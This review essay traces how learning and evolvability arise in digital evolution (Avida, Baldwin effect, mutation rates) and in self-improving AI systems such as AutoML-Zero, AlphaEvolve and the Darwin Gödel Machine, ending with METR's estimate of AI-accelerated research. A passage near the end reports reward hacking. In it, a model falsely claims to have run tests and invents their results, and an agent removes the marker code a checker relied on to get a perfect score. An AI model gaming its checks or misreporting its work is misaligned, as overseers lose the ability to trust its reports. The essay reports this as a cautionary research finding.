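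No particular simpler function was essential, however. The researchers tried withholding the reward for every combination of one or two simpler functions, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent). It evolved in 46 per cent when every function was rewarded, but chance could explain the difference.

The researchers also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The first organism in it to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The mutation just before EQU appeared knocked out a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. But when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU organism, it could no longer perform EQU. The evolution of a complex ability may therefore depend on a mutation that selection would normally eliminate.

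Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer about biology, but it doesn't settle how much the researchers contributed. Although nobody wrote the evolved programs, the researchers were aiming for EQU, and they chose all nine functions and set the reward for each.

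### Learning to follow a trail

An organism that performs EQU does so the same way all its life. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) asked whether organisms that change their behaviour with experience could evolve from an ancestor that couldn't move. The ancestor's genome consisted of blank instructions and one that made it reproduce.

Each organism started life alone at the beginning of a nutrient trail, which the software picked at random from four trails. Mutations could give a lineage instructions for stepping forward or back, turning 45 degrees left or right, and sensing the current cell. For every organism, sensing returned 0 where the trail went straight on and −1 in an empty cell off the trail. It also returned one number for a left turn and another for a right turn, but the software chose new values between 1 and 100 for each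 organism. If 17 meant left and 62 meant right for one organism, 62 might mean left for its offspring and 17 might mean nothing.

An organism's score was the number of new nutrient cells it visited, minus its steps onto empty cells, divided by the length of the trail. A higher score made its offspring run faster and so reproduce sooner. Populations could grow to 3,600 organisms, after which each new organism replaced an existing one chosen at random.

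The most common successful strategy, "error recovery", involved no learning. An organism using it turned the same way, say right, at every turn sign. If that took it off the trail, it stepped back and went left. An organism that learned did the same at its first mistake, but it also stored the number at that turn and went left whenever it found that number again. On a trail with 100 nutrients and 20 left turns, error recovery would leave the trail 20 times and score 80 per cent, while the learner would leave it once and score 99 per cent. The actual scores were similar, at 78 to 84 per cent for error recovery and 97 to 99 per cent for learning.

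In the first experiment, the researchers ran 50 populations in each of four environments, which differed mainly in how the trails began. For each strategy, the table shows the number of populations whose most common organism at the end could use it to finish the trail.

| How the trails began | By learning | By error recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 3 | 15 |
| First turn always left, second always right | 5 | 7 |
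| First two turns varied, but the number of straight cells before them predicted their direction | 3 | 20 |
| First two turns varied unpredictably | 0 | 0 |

Learning evolved in 11 of the 150 populations with a predictable start, or 7 per cent. One more population finished with a mixed strategy, and a few others learned but didn't finish. None of the 50 populations with an unpredictable start evolved an organism that got past the first turn. If learning had been just as likely in these populations, the chance of all 50 failing to evolve it would have been only about 2 per cent.

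### Why learning needed two kinds of pattern

To evolve learning, an ancestor that can't learn needs some patterns that stay the same across generations, because these let selection build the parts that learning will use. The unpredictable environment seemed to have the other conditions that make learning worthwhile. The turn signs changed between generations, so no genome could encode their meaning, but they stayed the same throughout an organism's life, so they were worth remembering. The fruit-fly experiments had pointed to much the same conditions, but in flies that could already learn.

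If the first turn is always to the right, for example, a mutation that makes an organism turn right there takes it further along the trail and raises its score. Selection can then favour moving, sensing and turning one at a time, long before the organism can learn anything. The value −1 also always meant that the organism had left the trail, so lineages could evolve a fixed response to it. Organisms that later evolved learning used that response to detect their mistakes.

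Pontes and colleagues reconstructed 21 lineages that had evolved learning. All of them evolved movement first, then sensing, then navigation by reflex, and finally learning. Every organism that learned by stepping off the trail had ancestors that had already evolved error recovery. Learning appeared suddenly. In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81 to 98 per cent by making the organism store the current sign in memory after recovering from an error. Its ancestors had carried the storage instructions for many generations without benefiting from them.

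An organism couldn't sense its score, so it needed another way to tell good results from bad. Pontes and colleagues describe the organism's evolved response to empty cells as part of an "intrinsic value system". The organism retreats from an empty cell as if it were unpleasant, and it learns to associate that reaction with the sign that led there. "Value" is an interpretation of what the code does, because no separate part of the program labels anything good or bad. The researchers supplied only the number −1, and its use as an error signal evolved through selection.

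Error recovery is a weak form of self-correction, because the organism repairs the mistake but relies on the environment to reveal it. Learning makes the correction last for the rest of the organism's life, which is self-improvement on a very small scale. Learning is harder to count as abduction. The organism does infer a hidden fact, the meaning of a sign, from evidence, but its program uses a fixed routine to choose between only two possible meanings.

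Selection for one kind of learning produced a more general ability to learn in some populations. In a second experiment, with 900 populations, the researchers swapped the meanings of the two turn signs about 85 per cent of the way along each trail. Some ability to relearn evolved in 18 populations (2 per cent). In 10 of these, the organisms could relearn any number of times, although none of their ancestors had experienced more than one swap. Organisms that could relearn also coped when the researchers replaced both signs with new ones.

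Learning was rare partly because error recovery already worked well. A learning program can also be longer and slower, so an organism that makes more mistakes may still outcompete one that learns by reproducing sooner. Cutting memory from 26 stored numbers to two, the minimum for the task, made no significant difference, so memory wasn't the obstacle.

The researchers rewarded organisms only for following trails, so learning evolved without being a direct target of selection. But they had arranged the environment to favour learning by choosing signs that made it the best strategy, and the predictable starts of the trails gave organisms a first chance to learn.

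### Replaying evolution

A 7 per cent success rate could mean that every population has the same small chance of evolving learning throughout, or that a few early mutations make learning likely in some populations but not others. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, tested these explanations by restarting evolution from the ancestors of successful learners.

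In a simplified version of the trail task, 16 of 200 populations evolved learning and 140 relied on error correction alone. The researchers then took four lineages that had evolved learning and started about 50 new populations from every fiftieth ancestor. They repeated this with every ancestor where the share of new populations that evolved learning rose most.

When populations started from the original ancestor of one lineage, 8 per cent evolved learning. The figure rose to 20 per cent for populations started from step 400, 44 per cent from step 450 and 84 per cent from step 500, although reliable learning didn't appear in the lineage itself until step 537. The organism at step 500 navigated poorly and couldn't learn, and it showed no obvious sign of how close its descendants were to learning. Across the four lineages, Ferguson and Ofria found that a single mutation could sharply raise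 the chance of learning even if it seemed unimportant when it occurred.

Three of the four lineages were the shortest that led to learning, so such jumps may be less typical of slower lineages. But if more complex abilities evolve in a similar way, an experiment that ends without them may have been far from producing them or close to it, and the organisms' behaviour won't necessarily show which.

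### The start-up problem

Learning usually takes time, and an organism may not benefit from it at first. Kozielska and Weissing (2024) encountered this problem with simulated foragers in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*. Each forager had a small neural network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. It lived for 500 time steps, first sampling food to improve its predictions and then eating for the rest of its life. The more energy it gained, the more offspring it had.

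The researchers supplied the learning rule. After each sample, the network adjusts the four weights that lead to its output by

Δw = L(Q − Q<sub>p</sub>)x,

where L is the learning rate, Q is the food's true quality, Q<sub>p</sub> is the predicted quality and x is the activity of the node that the weight comes from. If the network predicts 0.3, the true quality is 0.8, the activity is 0.4 and L is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Offspring inherit the weights their parent was born with, not the ones it learned.

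A population starts with random networks, in which adjusting four weights may not help. Foragers that skip learning have more time to eat, so selection can shrink the learning period to almost nothing before the rest of the network can use it. After that, selection for learning is weak. The researchers therefore fixed the learning period at 20 samples for 10,000 generations while the weights and the learning rate evolved, and then let the length of the period evolve too.

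Learning usually survived if the best food changed often or by a large amount. When the best food changed every generation, the typical learning period settled at about 17 samples. When it changed only slightly and only once every 100 generations, learning disappeared, because inherited preferences did just as well and left more time for eating. In some runs learning disappeared and later evolved again, so evolution can sometimes overcome the start-up problem, at least in descendants of learners.

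Making learning more valuable didn't necessarily help it to evolve. When only a narrow range of cues indicated good food, bad choices did more harm, but learning evolved less easily. Kozielska and Weissing suggest this was because most samples were of almost worthless food and gave little idea of where the good food was.

These simulations show when selection preserves learning, but not how learning begins, because the researchers supplied both the rule and the first 20 lessons. The trail followers in Avida were given neither. They seem to have avoided the start-up problem because organisms that used error recovery were already making informative mistakes as they fed, so remembering one didn't require a separate period of learning.

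### How learning can speed up evolution

Learning can also help other abilities evolve, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it with a deliberately extreme example in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

In their model, an organism has 20 possible neural connections, each controlled by one gene. The gene can make the connection present (1), make it absent (0), or leave it to learning (?). Only one of the 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations is useful. An organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right, so selection alone cannot favor organisms that are closer to the useful combination.

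The organism in this model learns by trying random settings for its undecided connections, stopping if it finds the right combination. The table shows its chance of success within 1,000 tries if every connection its genes specify is correct.

| Connections left to learning | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
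| 9 | 512 | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

Selection can now favour partial solutions. An organism with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones has a good chance of learning the answer, and one more correct gene improves that chance. A single wrong gene still rules out success, but organisms with no wrong genes aren't very rare. If each gene has a 50% chance of being undecided, a 25% chance of being right and a 25% chance of being wrong, the chance that an organism has no wrong genes is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 315, so a population of 1,000 would contain about three.

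The correct genes therefore spread, and the population needs far fewer organisms than blind search would. Without learning, the simulated populations never solved the problem. Even if an organism happened to have the right genes, mating with a different organism would probably break up the combination in its offspring. In the learning populations, the last few connections tend to stay genetically undecided, because organisms can learn them in a few tries and there is little selection pressure to fix them.

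The model depends on some generous assumptions. The organism must recognise the right combination when it finds it, and Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can work. The trail followers' response to empty cells played a similar role. The number of tries also limits the benefit. With 60 connections, 1,000 guesses per lifetime would hardly help. A learner that used partial feedback could do much better, but only if the problem provided it.

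### Short-sighted selection of mutation rates

The Baldwin effect does not change how offspring vary. Second-order improvement in a lineage would require selection to improve the supply of useful variation, for example by adjusting the mutation rate. If the rate is too low, improvements seldom appear, but if it is too high, most offspring are defective.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates*, first ran Avida populations at 15 fixed mutation rates to find the best one. Over about 15,000 generations, populations adapted most at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. The researchers then let each organism inherit its parent's mutation rate with small random changes. Populations ended far below the best rate whether they started above or below it, and those that started above it passed through it without stopping.

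Direct contests showed why. The researchers put organisms with the best long-term mutation rate against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. The organisms that didn't mutate won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, because they had no defective offspring and their rivals' long-term advantage didn't have time to take effect.

This short-sightedness is worst when improvement requires crossing a fitness valley, a series of changes that reduce fitness before they raise it. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation that made EQU possible was the first step across a very short valley. In simple worlds that Clune and colleagues built, mutation rates evolved close to the best value when there was no valley or only a narrow one, but fell far below it when valleys were wide. The decline reinforces itself because a population that mutates less takes longer to cross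 a valley, which leaves more time for organisms with even lower mutation rates to take over.

### When changing environments favour evolvability

Clune and colleagues found that changing which functions earned rewards didn't solve the problem. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from switching back and forth between two environments. One environment rewarded three logic tasks and penalised three others, and the second did the reverse. The researchers compared constant conditions with switches about every 3, 30 or 300 generations.

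Switching the environment every 30 generations changed the effects of mutations. At the end of each run, the researchers took the most common organism, made every version of it that differed by one or two instructions (more than three million in all), and counted those that were perfectly adapted to the other environment. There were typically about 45,800 after 30-generation switching, compared with about 4,600 after 300-generation switching and at most one or so in constant environments. The lineages had evolved programs in which one or two mutations could restore behaviour that their ancestors had recently needed.

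Mutation rates also stayed higher. Populations that began with 0.001 errors per copied instruction ended at about 0.0009 after 30-generation switching, but at about 0.000007 in a constant environment. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems. For a genome of 100 instructions, a rate of 0.0009 is about 0.09 mutations per generation, roughly 50 times below the best rate Clune and colleagues found for their environment. Populations that started at 0.0001 also finished much lower, at about 0.0002. The switching seems to have done more to stop rates from collapsing than to guide them all to one ideal value.

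Evolved mutation rates helped lineages acquire new tasks, whereas having useful variants close by helped only when familiar conditions returned. Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved organisms to a world with 127 new tasks. Among lineages that had evolved with the same fixed mutation rate, evolutionary history made no clear difference. When the rates had been free to evolve, lineages from the 30-generation environment typically acquired about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. When the researchers transplanted these evolved rates into organisms from the fixed-rate experiments, those organisms gained the advantage too.

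Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, had already found a similar conflict. They alternated periods that rewarded EQU with periods that either severely penalised it or did not reward it. Populations that faced the severe penalty regained and lost EQU very quickly. Those that only lost the reward were better at evolving entirely new tasks, probably because repeated penalties had removed much of the variation in the other populations.

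Selection can therefore improve a lineage's capacity to evolve without anyone rewarding that capacity directly. The improvement depends on how fast and how severely the environment changes, both of which the researchers controlled, and lineages may mainly become better at returning to old solutions. Generating hypotheses would need something closer to the ability to produce useful variants for conditions the lineage has never met.

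### Language models that stop mutating

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied the same tension in very small language models that reproduce with errors. In one experiment, 100 models per generation competed under a fixed computing budget. The share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 per cent for the first model to an average of 92 per cent after 16 generations, because accurate copiers left more working offspring. The models became much better at reproducing but produced far less variation for selection to use.

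In a further experiment, the models passed on their weights with random mutations, and selection favoured those that could control a simple simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The ancestor handled half of the cases correctly, and its surviving descendants improved only to an average of 57 to 60 per cent. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve populations survived by evolving a way to switch mutation off, after which every child was identical to its parent. When Hintze gave identical children a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out.

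The task itself wasn't too hard, since a single lineage in a separate experiment evolved a perfect controller in 107 steps. That lineage's ancestor was designed with a mechanism that directed most of the variation at the controller and spared the parts needed for reproduction. A mutation later damaged this mechanism. In the populations that inherited weights, the same mutations affected both the controller and the parts needed for reproduction, so anything that reduced damage to reproduction also reduced the chance of a better controller.

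Abilities that didn't affect reproduction decayed. One lineage could answer 100 factual questions at the start but only 84 after 300 steps. An ability to reason would presumably decay too if it didn't help a model reproduce. Hintze also notes that a large language model designed the first replicators, so the experiments don't show how such a system could arise by itself.

Switching mutation off completely is worse for a lineage than having a very low rate. In the main Avida experiments, the software kept making small proportional changes to each organism's mutation rate however low it fell, so a population could always recover a higher rate. Hintze's frozen populations couldn't recover, because a lineage that copies itself perfectly can't produce the mutation that would make it vary again. A changing environment kept mutation rates up in Kumawat and colleagues' experiments, so it might keep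 a lineage from reaching that state, but it couldn't restart evolution once mutation had stopped.

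## Search programs that improve learning algorithms and AI agents

A digital organism has to copy itself before it can do anything else, but engineers who want a better learning algorithm can skip that problem. They define a score, and a search program finds a method by copying the candidates that score highest. These systems are poor evidence about undirected selection, because the engineers chose which ability to select for. But they show how much of a method a search can find when it has a clear target. Some also apply the search to the program that makes the improvements.

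### Evolving a learning algorithm from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematics. They chose 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, taking a sine, multiplying a matrix by a vector and drawing a random number. They left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning, so a program that learned by gradient descent would have to work out its own gradients.

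Each candidate program has three parts. Setup sets the starting values, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn receives the right answer and can change what is in memory. A fixed outer program runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new examples to get a score. In each cycle of evolution, the computer typically picks ten candidates at random, copies the best of them, usually mutates the copy, and deletes the oldest candidate in the population. A mutation can add or remove an instruction, change a detail of one, or scramble a whole part, and nothing steers it toward changes that would help.

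Good programs are rare in this space. For a simple linear problem, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written learner, even though the researchers had limited the search to the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and random search found no good programs for nonlinear problems.

For nonlinear problems, the researchers generated data with small two-layer neural networks that had random weights. Evolution produced a program that contained such a network and trained it by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, which works backwards from the error in the output to the change that each weight needs.

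The evolved version differs slightly from textbook backpropagation. Suppose a unit in the middle of the network has an activity of 2, and the error multiplied by the learning rate is 0.1. Backpropagation would raise the unit's outgoing weight by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The evolved program raises it by 0.1, because it checks only whether the unit is active, not how strongly. It computes the changes to the first layer correctly.

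The researchers greatly helped this rediscovery by limiting the search to 14 operations, all of which appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and by fixing the number of instructions in each part. They removed this help in a larger experiment, which started from empty programs, allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn, and used small image-classification tasks. It ran on 10,000 processor cores for about five days. At the reported speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, that comes to between 9 and 43 trillion programs, though many were duplicates that the computer didn't need to test again.

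In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new tasks. The researchers then tuned the constants in the best program, which reached 84.1 per cent accuracy on the final test. The hand-designed network reached 82.2 per cent after being tuned with as much computation as they had used to find and tune the evolved program. The evolved program scaled its gradients to a standard length and added up the weights from every stage of training. People had already invented versions of both techniques.

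In other runs, the researchers started from the rediscovered network and selected only for accuracy, and evolution adapted the algorithm to its circumstances. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, a known remedy for scarce data. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer.

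The fixed outer program limits what these results show about design. It includes a learning step for every candidate, supplies the correct answers during that step, and scores the candidate on what it has learned. People had therefore already decided that the candidates should learn, and evolution produced the methods for doing so. The procedure for mutating and selecting programs also stayed the same, so there was no second-order improvement.

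### A learning rule found with gradients

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained a much stronger learning rule in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They represented the rule as a neural network. As an agent plays a game, it chooses actions and makes predictions. The rule network takes in these outputs and the rewards that follow, and produces targets. Gradient descent then adjusts the agent's weights so that its outputs move toward the targets.

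The researchers trained the rule network by gradient descent as well. They calculated how a small change in the rule would affect what a population of agents learned, and therefore how much reward the agents later earned, then adjusted the rule to increase that reward. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, the resulting rule beat all existing rules, including the hand-designed MuZero. It also outperformed several leading methods on games that weren't used to discover it. The researchers hadn't specified what the agents' extra predictions should mean, but some came to anticipate important events such as rewards.

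This is good evidence that a learning rule can be among the best available without people designing it. The search followed gradients, so the result isn't evidence about blind variation. People also wrote the method that improved the rule, and that method never changed.

### Requiring proof before a change

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that could, in theory, rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. The program starts with a formula for utility, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime, and with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what is known of its environment. It then searches for rewrites, and makes one only after proving that making it now would give higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

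This condition is strict because a rewrite must be better than leaving the code as it is, which includes continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 10 to 12, but continuing to search would give an expected reward of 15. The statement the machine must prove before making the rewrite is then false, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its resources and the way it searches for proofs.

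The drawback is that the machine can't make an improvement unless it can prove the benefit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system of this power leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. The difficulty is more basic for today's AI agents, because nobody knows how to derive from axioms whether an extra search tool will help a language model write better code. Jenny Zhang and other researchers have argued that this depends on how the model was trained and what else is in its input.

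### Language models as the source of variation

More recent systems use a language model to propose changes, then test them instead of proving that they will help. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A person gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and has a language model "mutate" some of the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The evaluator runs each new program, and those that work and score well join the population.

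A search like this can stall if slight variations on one program take over. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two precautions. The system can divide its programs into separate "islands", or keep the best program of each kind, so that a short program doesn't have to compete with a long one. Barricelli and Cicala's team used separate regions for much the same reason.

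AlphaEvolve's developers reported that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses, including scheduling data centres and designing circuits. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of language models that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. This is a small step toward second-order improvement, since it makes the next model faster to train, though no better at proposing changes.

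In AlphaEvolve, Gemini proposes the changes to programs. It had already learned from a vast amount of human-written code and mathematics, so its changes are more like a programmer's revisions than random copying errors. If a search of this kind produced backpropagation, that would be little evidence that selection can discover it, because the model could have written it from memory. AutoML-Zero is better evidence of what selection can find by itself, although it is weaker as engineering.

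People also keep contributing after they supply the three starting items. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months, adjusting the constraints and scores until the system found valid solutions.

### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to the program that does the editing. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code, which contains the agent's instructions, tools and way of working. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) changes this code but not the model's weights. Since editing an agent is a coding task, an agent that becomes better at coding should also become better at improving itself.

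The DGM begins with an archive that contains a single agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, but so are agents that have had few working offspring.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
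3. The parent, which runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents can be written as

w = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n),

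where w is the agent's weight in the draw, α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four such offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker but neglected agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and its best descendant solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

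The original agent could only view or overwrite an entire file. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. Programmers had already built features like these into other coding agents, so the search seems to have found a good combination of known ideas.

The second step looks a lot like abduction. Given a failure, the o1 model proposes a weakness in the agent that could explain it, and the benchmark then tests whether the remedy helps. But o1 could already do this before the search started. Its input also included the official tests that the parent's answer had failed, so this is the weaker kind of self-correction, in which someone else's test reveals the error.

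### Whether the improver improved

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the DGM one at a time to find out which mattered. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of the tasks, so they differ from the full-benchmark scores.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
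| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row comes closest to a test of second-order improvement. The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when the editors could improve too, but by only 19 when the original agent made all the edits. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent and varied little, so luck is unlikely to explain the result there.

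However, a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run with the frozen editor cost about $10,000. Both runs had the same number of rounds, but the better agents used more computation in each. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra spending.

Another sign that the editors improved is that 51 per cent of new agents in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every edit. A lineage that produces fewer broken offspring has become more evolvable in one respect. But the figure was also 33 per cent in the version without an archive, where agents edited themselves, so self-editing can't be the whole explanation.

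The archive mattered even more than the improving editor. Without it, the SWE-bench score barely rose, because every later agent had to build on the latest change, even if that change was bad. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. As in Avida, these setbacks preceded a better result. The archive also let the search recover from changes that led to no improvement.

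The improvements sometimes carried over to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. The Polyglot agents had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and almost none of their gain remained with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 35.6 per cent and the evolved one 36.8 per cent. That agent may have evolved mostly to make up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

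### Judging agents by their descendants

The DGM can't change its rules for choosing parents and keeping agents, and these rules rely on an agent's own score, which poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Selection in Avida similarly favored immediate over long-term success when it drove mutation rates too low. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews, addresses the DGM's problem by scoring an agent together with all its descendants.

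Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks but its descendants solved only 18 of 80, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 42 of 80. Agent A has the better individual score, at 60 per cent against 40. But the system pools each agent's results with those of its descendants, which gives 30 of 100 for A and 50 of 100 for B, so B is the more promising parent. Natural selection has no such record of descendants' results. The researchers built a preference for long-term results into the search, so this doesn't show that selection would develop one.

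Other successors make more of the system editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Letting the evaluator evolve

All these systems rely on a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve as well. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

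The search runs in stages, and in each stage one evaluator, such as an AI agent that reviews code, grades all the agents that write code. Meanwhile, the system evolves candidate evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it did better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

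On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, the best agent from this search solved 82.1 per cent of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0 per cent for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. With a standard set of tools, the same model at that setting solved 68.8 per cent. The evolved reviewer seems to have helped by giving the search a second source of feedback after tests alone had stopped leading to better agents.

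A related experiment changed the task instead of the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search put increasingly large obstacles in the robot's path. The researchers then tested whether the same agents could write reward functions that taught the robot to jump, a skill the search had never scored. All five runs with growing obstacles succeeded, compared with three of five without them. Five runs of each kind are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the evidence from Avida that a changing environment can prepare a population for something new.

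Evolving evaluators are most useful where no test exists, as in writing scientific papers. In the paper-writing experiment, the share of AI-written papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent. This increase is hard to interpret, because an AI reviewer can accept a paper that isn't good science. Partly for this reason, Iacob and colleagues check their evaluators against human decisions, so people still set the standard even though they no longer write the evaluator. Without that check, the AI writers and reviewers could drift together toward papers that nobody else values.

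### When a high score misses the point

A search keeps whatever raises the score, even if it isn't what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 surprising results from digital evolution, and badly specified fitness functions were common enough to form one of their four categories. The systems described above provide two clear examples.

When the AutoML-Zero search used data from only one neural network, the evolved program stored that network's weights as constants and gave the right answers without learning. Backpropagation appeared only when the search used many networks with different weights, so that no fixed set of constants could work for all of them. Learning had evolved under much the same condition in the fruit flies and in Avida's trail followers.

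The second comes from a separate experiment with the DGM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it hadn't, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues evolved agents to stop this. Their software added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with honest methods, in a lineage that had tried changes such as deleting invented results from the text. Another got a perfect score after two rounds of changes by removing the code that wrote the markers. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the checker found nothing wrong, but the model could still invent results. The agent had been instructed not to change the markers, and it couldn't see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues found that similar behavior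 was more common when agents could see that code.

The same problem would arise if a judge scored explanations by how convincing they were in order to evolve abduction, because selection would favour whatever convinced the judge. Evidence that a system can really explain things has to come from tests that played no part in selecting it, such as checking whether its explanations correctly predict what happens in new situations.

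### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the September 2026 survey, compares studies of systems that modify themselves. It finds that such systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, become better at producing further ones. It finds no demonstration of self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates. The DGM results fit that description, since its editors probably improved but its model and search rules did not.

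AI companies may provide evidence on a larger scale, because they use their own models to help develop the next ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether this sped up the company's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

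For second-order improvement, the cause of the acceleration matters more than the speed, since a company can also progress faster by hiring people or buying more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in speed, and progress without it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

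Outsiders can't check this guess properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

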